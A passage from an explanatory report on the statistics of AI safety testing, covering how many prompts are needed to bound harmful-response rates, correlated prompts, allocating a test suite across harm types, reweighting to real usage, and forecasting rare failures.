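With p = 1% and 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. The next table shows how many prompts are needed to support different claims, and its last row uses the standard formula to extend the figure of 3,679 to lower failure rates.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that fails at rate p would get a clean result less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
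| A clean result is 10 times as likely from a model that fails half as often | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| A clean result is 100 times as likely from such a model | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another | 3,679 | About 37,000 | About 371,000 |

The formulas are correct, and the main figures match when recalculated. However, Kaur overstates what current benchmarks can do in writing that they support every certification claim at a 1% failure rate, because the 100-fold claim requires 915 prompts, more than AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT or XSTest has.

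If the less safe of two models fails on 1% of prompts, then zero failures and exactly one failure on a 520-prompt test both favour the safer model, though zero failures is stronger evidence. The less safe model would fail 5.2 times on average and the safer one 2.6 times, so a single failure is about seven times as likely from the safer one. If the less safe model's failure rate is 0.1%, a single failure is instead 1.5 times as likely from the less safe model.

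Better-aimed trials can replace thousands of prompts. Suppose a red team would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. The team's failure is then nine times as likely with the safe model. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But if the team would also succeed against the safe model 85% of the time, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with the safe model. Kaur points out that a whole red-team exercise counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred prompts, because each attempt depends on the last. The evaluator also needs to measure the team's success rates on models known to be safe or unsafe, and developers almost never publish these rates.

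### When prompts are not independent

Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than an independent prompt would. Suppose a family has m prompts, each result has variance v, and any two results have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of the family's total is then mv + m(m − 1)ρv. For independent prompts it would be mv. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

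design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

When families are large, even a weak correlation between their prompts greatly reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so a suite of 500 prompts measures the average failure rate about as precisely as 147 independent ones.

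Kaur advises against putting 147 into the formula, which would raise the upper bound from 0.6% to 2.0%, because the design effect describes the spread of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own failure rate, is more accurate. For 20 families of 25 with the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.2%, double the 0.6% bound that ignores clustering.

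Repeated responses to one prompt are also correlated. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

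Calculating the design effect requires grouping the prompts into families. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025, accepted for a 2026 workshop) presents a Bayesian method that infers these groups from embeddings. The method tries many numbers of clusters, gives more weight to those that best explain the results, and estimates one rate for each cluster. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the cluster rates. Suppose a suite has eight rewordings of one fraud request, which all draw harmful responses, and two unrelated requests that the model refuses. The raw failure rate is 80%, but the average over the three distinct requests is 33%.

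The tests used two small models and four sets of prompts from Garak, a security testing toolkit. Counting prompts overstated the number of independent ones by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The correction reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. On one set, the two models' raw rates were 31% and 21%, and the corrected rates were 26% and 24%. When people labelled the clusters instead, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Which model appears safer can therefore depend on how the prompts are grouped.

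The method also needs adjusting for rare failures. It initially assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each cluster. If the model passes a cluster's only prompt, the estimated failure rate is 33%. After 25 passes and no failures, it is still 3.7%. A safety suite with many small clusters would need a starting assumption that favours low rates.

### Building a suite of 600 prompts

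Neyman allocation, a standard way to divide a testing budget, gives each group prompts in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For pass-fail results with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when there are no failures. A suite builder can replace size with severity so that serious harms get more prompts.

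Applying the rule mechanically is dangerous because if a trial run finds no weapons failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero and weapons gets no further prompts. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds a related problem in decisions about whether to release a model update: Neyman allocation can undersample the prompts that limit how quickly evidence accumulates. In one example, it labels such a prompt about a sixth as often as another.

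The gain in precision is also modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several allocation rules on a general knowledge test. Equal and proportional splits had about 91% of the squared error of simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman split had about 84%. A builder can therefore set a minimum number of prompts for each harm type without losing much overall precision.

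Suppose a builder wants 600 prompts on five harm types and has a pool of 4,000. The builder first removes near-duplicates and invalid prompts, which leaves 2,320. The builder then reserves 60 places for each type, 300 in total, because 60 results without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%.

The builder decides how to divide the other 300 by running the first 60 prompts of each type on an earlier model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a similar two-step procedure for deciding how often to repeat each question. The builder adds one to the failures and two to the prompts to keep the estimated failure rate above zero. For weapons, no failures in 60 prompts becomes 1 ÷ 62, or 1.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.126. Multiplying that standard deviation by a severity of 10 gives 1.26. The products for all five types add up to 2.95,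 so weapons gets 1.26 ÷ 2.95, or 43%, of the other 300.

| Harm type | Pool | After cleaning | Minimum | Failures in trial run | Severity | Extra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2,000 | 900 | 60 | 11 | 1 | 40 | 100 |
| Hate | 900 | 600 | 60 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| Privacy | 500 | 350 | 60 | 8 | 1 | 36 | 96 |
| Self-harm | 350 | 260 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 66 | 126 |
| Biological weapons | 250 | 210 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 128 | 188 |

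A random 600 from the original pool would have about 300 prompts on fraud and 38 on weapons. The severity figures are invented.

Within each type, the builder picks prompts at random from the cleaned pool. The trial run affects how many prompts a type gets but not which ones, so it does not fill the suite with prompts that an earlier model failed. The suite then stays fixed. Suppose a new model gets these results.

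| Harm type | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 12 of 100 | 12.0% | 19% |
| Hate | 6 of 90 | 6.7% | 13% |
| Privacy | 9 of 96 | 9.4% | 16% |
| Self-harm | 2 of 126 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Biological weapons | 0 of 188 | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The weapons result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1%. If the release decision depends on a rate below 0.1%, the builder needs nearly 3,000 independent weapons prompts, and the pool has only 210. The report should include this limitation and name the other evidence the decision relies on.

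### Why the raw average is not the failure rate in use

The model in the example failed on 29 of 600 prompts, or 4.8%. That figure depends on the mix of prompts, which here included 188 on weapons and only 100 on fraud. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity that depends on the chosen distribution of attacks and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable.

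If the evaluator knows what share of real harmful requests concerns each type, reweighting can bring the average closer to the rate in use:

estimated rate = Σ (over every type) of usage share × failure rate.

If the shares are 60% for fraud, 20% for hate, 15% for privacy, 4.9% for self-harm and 0.1% for weapons, the estimated rate is 10.0%, about twice the raw average. Fraud contributes 7.2 of those 10 percentage points.

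The reweighted figure uses 600 prompts, but most of its weight falls on the 100 fraud prompts. Its standard error is therefore 2.1 percentage points, about the same as for 210 requests drawn at random from real use. Like the frequency weighting shown earlier, it also barely reflects rare harms, since failing on every weapons prompt would raise it by only 0.1 points. The evaluator should therefore publish it beside the results by type.

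*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of add-on skills for AI agents, shows how much reweighting can help. It deliberately oversampled skills that come with scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but only 11.5% of the full collection. Reweighting lowered the estimated share of vulnerable skills from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% found by an automated scan of the full collection.

Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to safety results. They multiplied failure rates from AIR-Bench 2024 by each category's share of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4% of prompts about sexual content and 15.2% of those about violence and extremism. Because sexual content was much more common in WildChat (5.93% of queries compared with 0.79%), the estimated frequencies were 1.15% and 0.12% of all queries. (The paper's main text swaps the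 two refusal rates, and these figures follow its appendix.)

This calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts on a subject resemble what users type about it. They often don't, because builders choose prompts that are clear, varied or difficult. Reweighting by harm type corrects the mix of types but not the mix of prompts within each type.

Developers with access to user conversations can avoid much of this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, had an unreleased model write the next response, and counted the failures. They compared this method with testing on difficult prompts that had caused failures before. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92%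 of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, mostly because the replay did not reproduce the real system closely enough. Outsiders can use WildChat instead of recent OpenAI traffic, but its estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the OpenAI data.

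Replaying conversations also misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which is the same reweighting with finer groups.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within one in a million takes about 10 million random trials, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Researchers have tried to avoid running so many trials by extrapolating from small tests, or by making failures more frequent and correcting the estimate afterwards.

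Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, extrapolate. They start with the probability that each query produces a given harmful output, which can be far below 1% but still above zero. They then look at the most dangerous queries in a small test and ask how much worse the most dangerous query in a larger group would be. For a query with probability p, they calculate

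score = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. The line then gives these forecasts.

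| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used queries for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

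A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell whether a failure is likely to happen once a year or every day. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one prewritten harmful output, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. A smaller test with freely written responses also gave accurate forecasts.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the straight line continues beyond the test. Real attackers violate the first assumption when they change their approach after each refusal. The second assumption is hard to check because the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Each forecast also depends on only ten queries, so it can change noticeably with the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that such forecasts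 become more accurate.

Angell and colleagues estimate the query probabilities with fewer samples. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 25 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original would produce each of them one five-hundredth as often. The estimate is 25 ÷ 500 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful responses 95% of the time.

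This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators can't use it on commercial models. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen queries, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a request already in the test. They had randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the test and the forecast.

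Importance sampling can also focus on inputs where a model fails. Kim and colleagues took several school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, a single value accounted for 82% of a model's failures. Their program learned to sample such values more often, used weights to correct for the oversampling, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. The method may suit safety prompts built from templates, where a builder can vary the harm, style and language separately, but nobody has shown that harmful responses cluster as neatly as arithmetic mistakes.

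*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing models that evaluators can reach only through a public interface. The method breaks a rare event into stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of similar prompts pass the next, and so on, four stages lead to an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations. But the experiments tested for overlong and repetitive responses, not harmful ones, and the prompts were artificial strings of words. Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.
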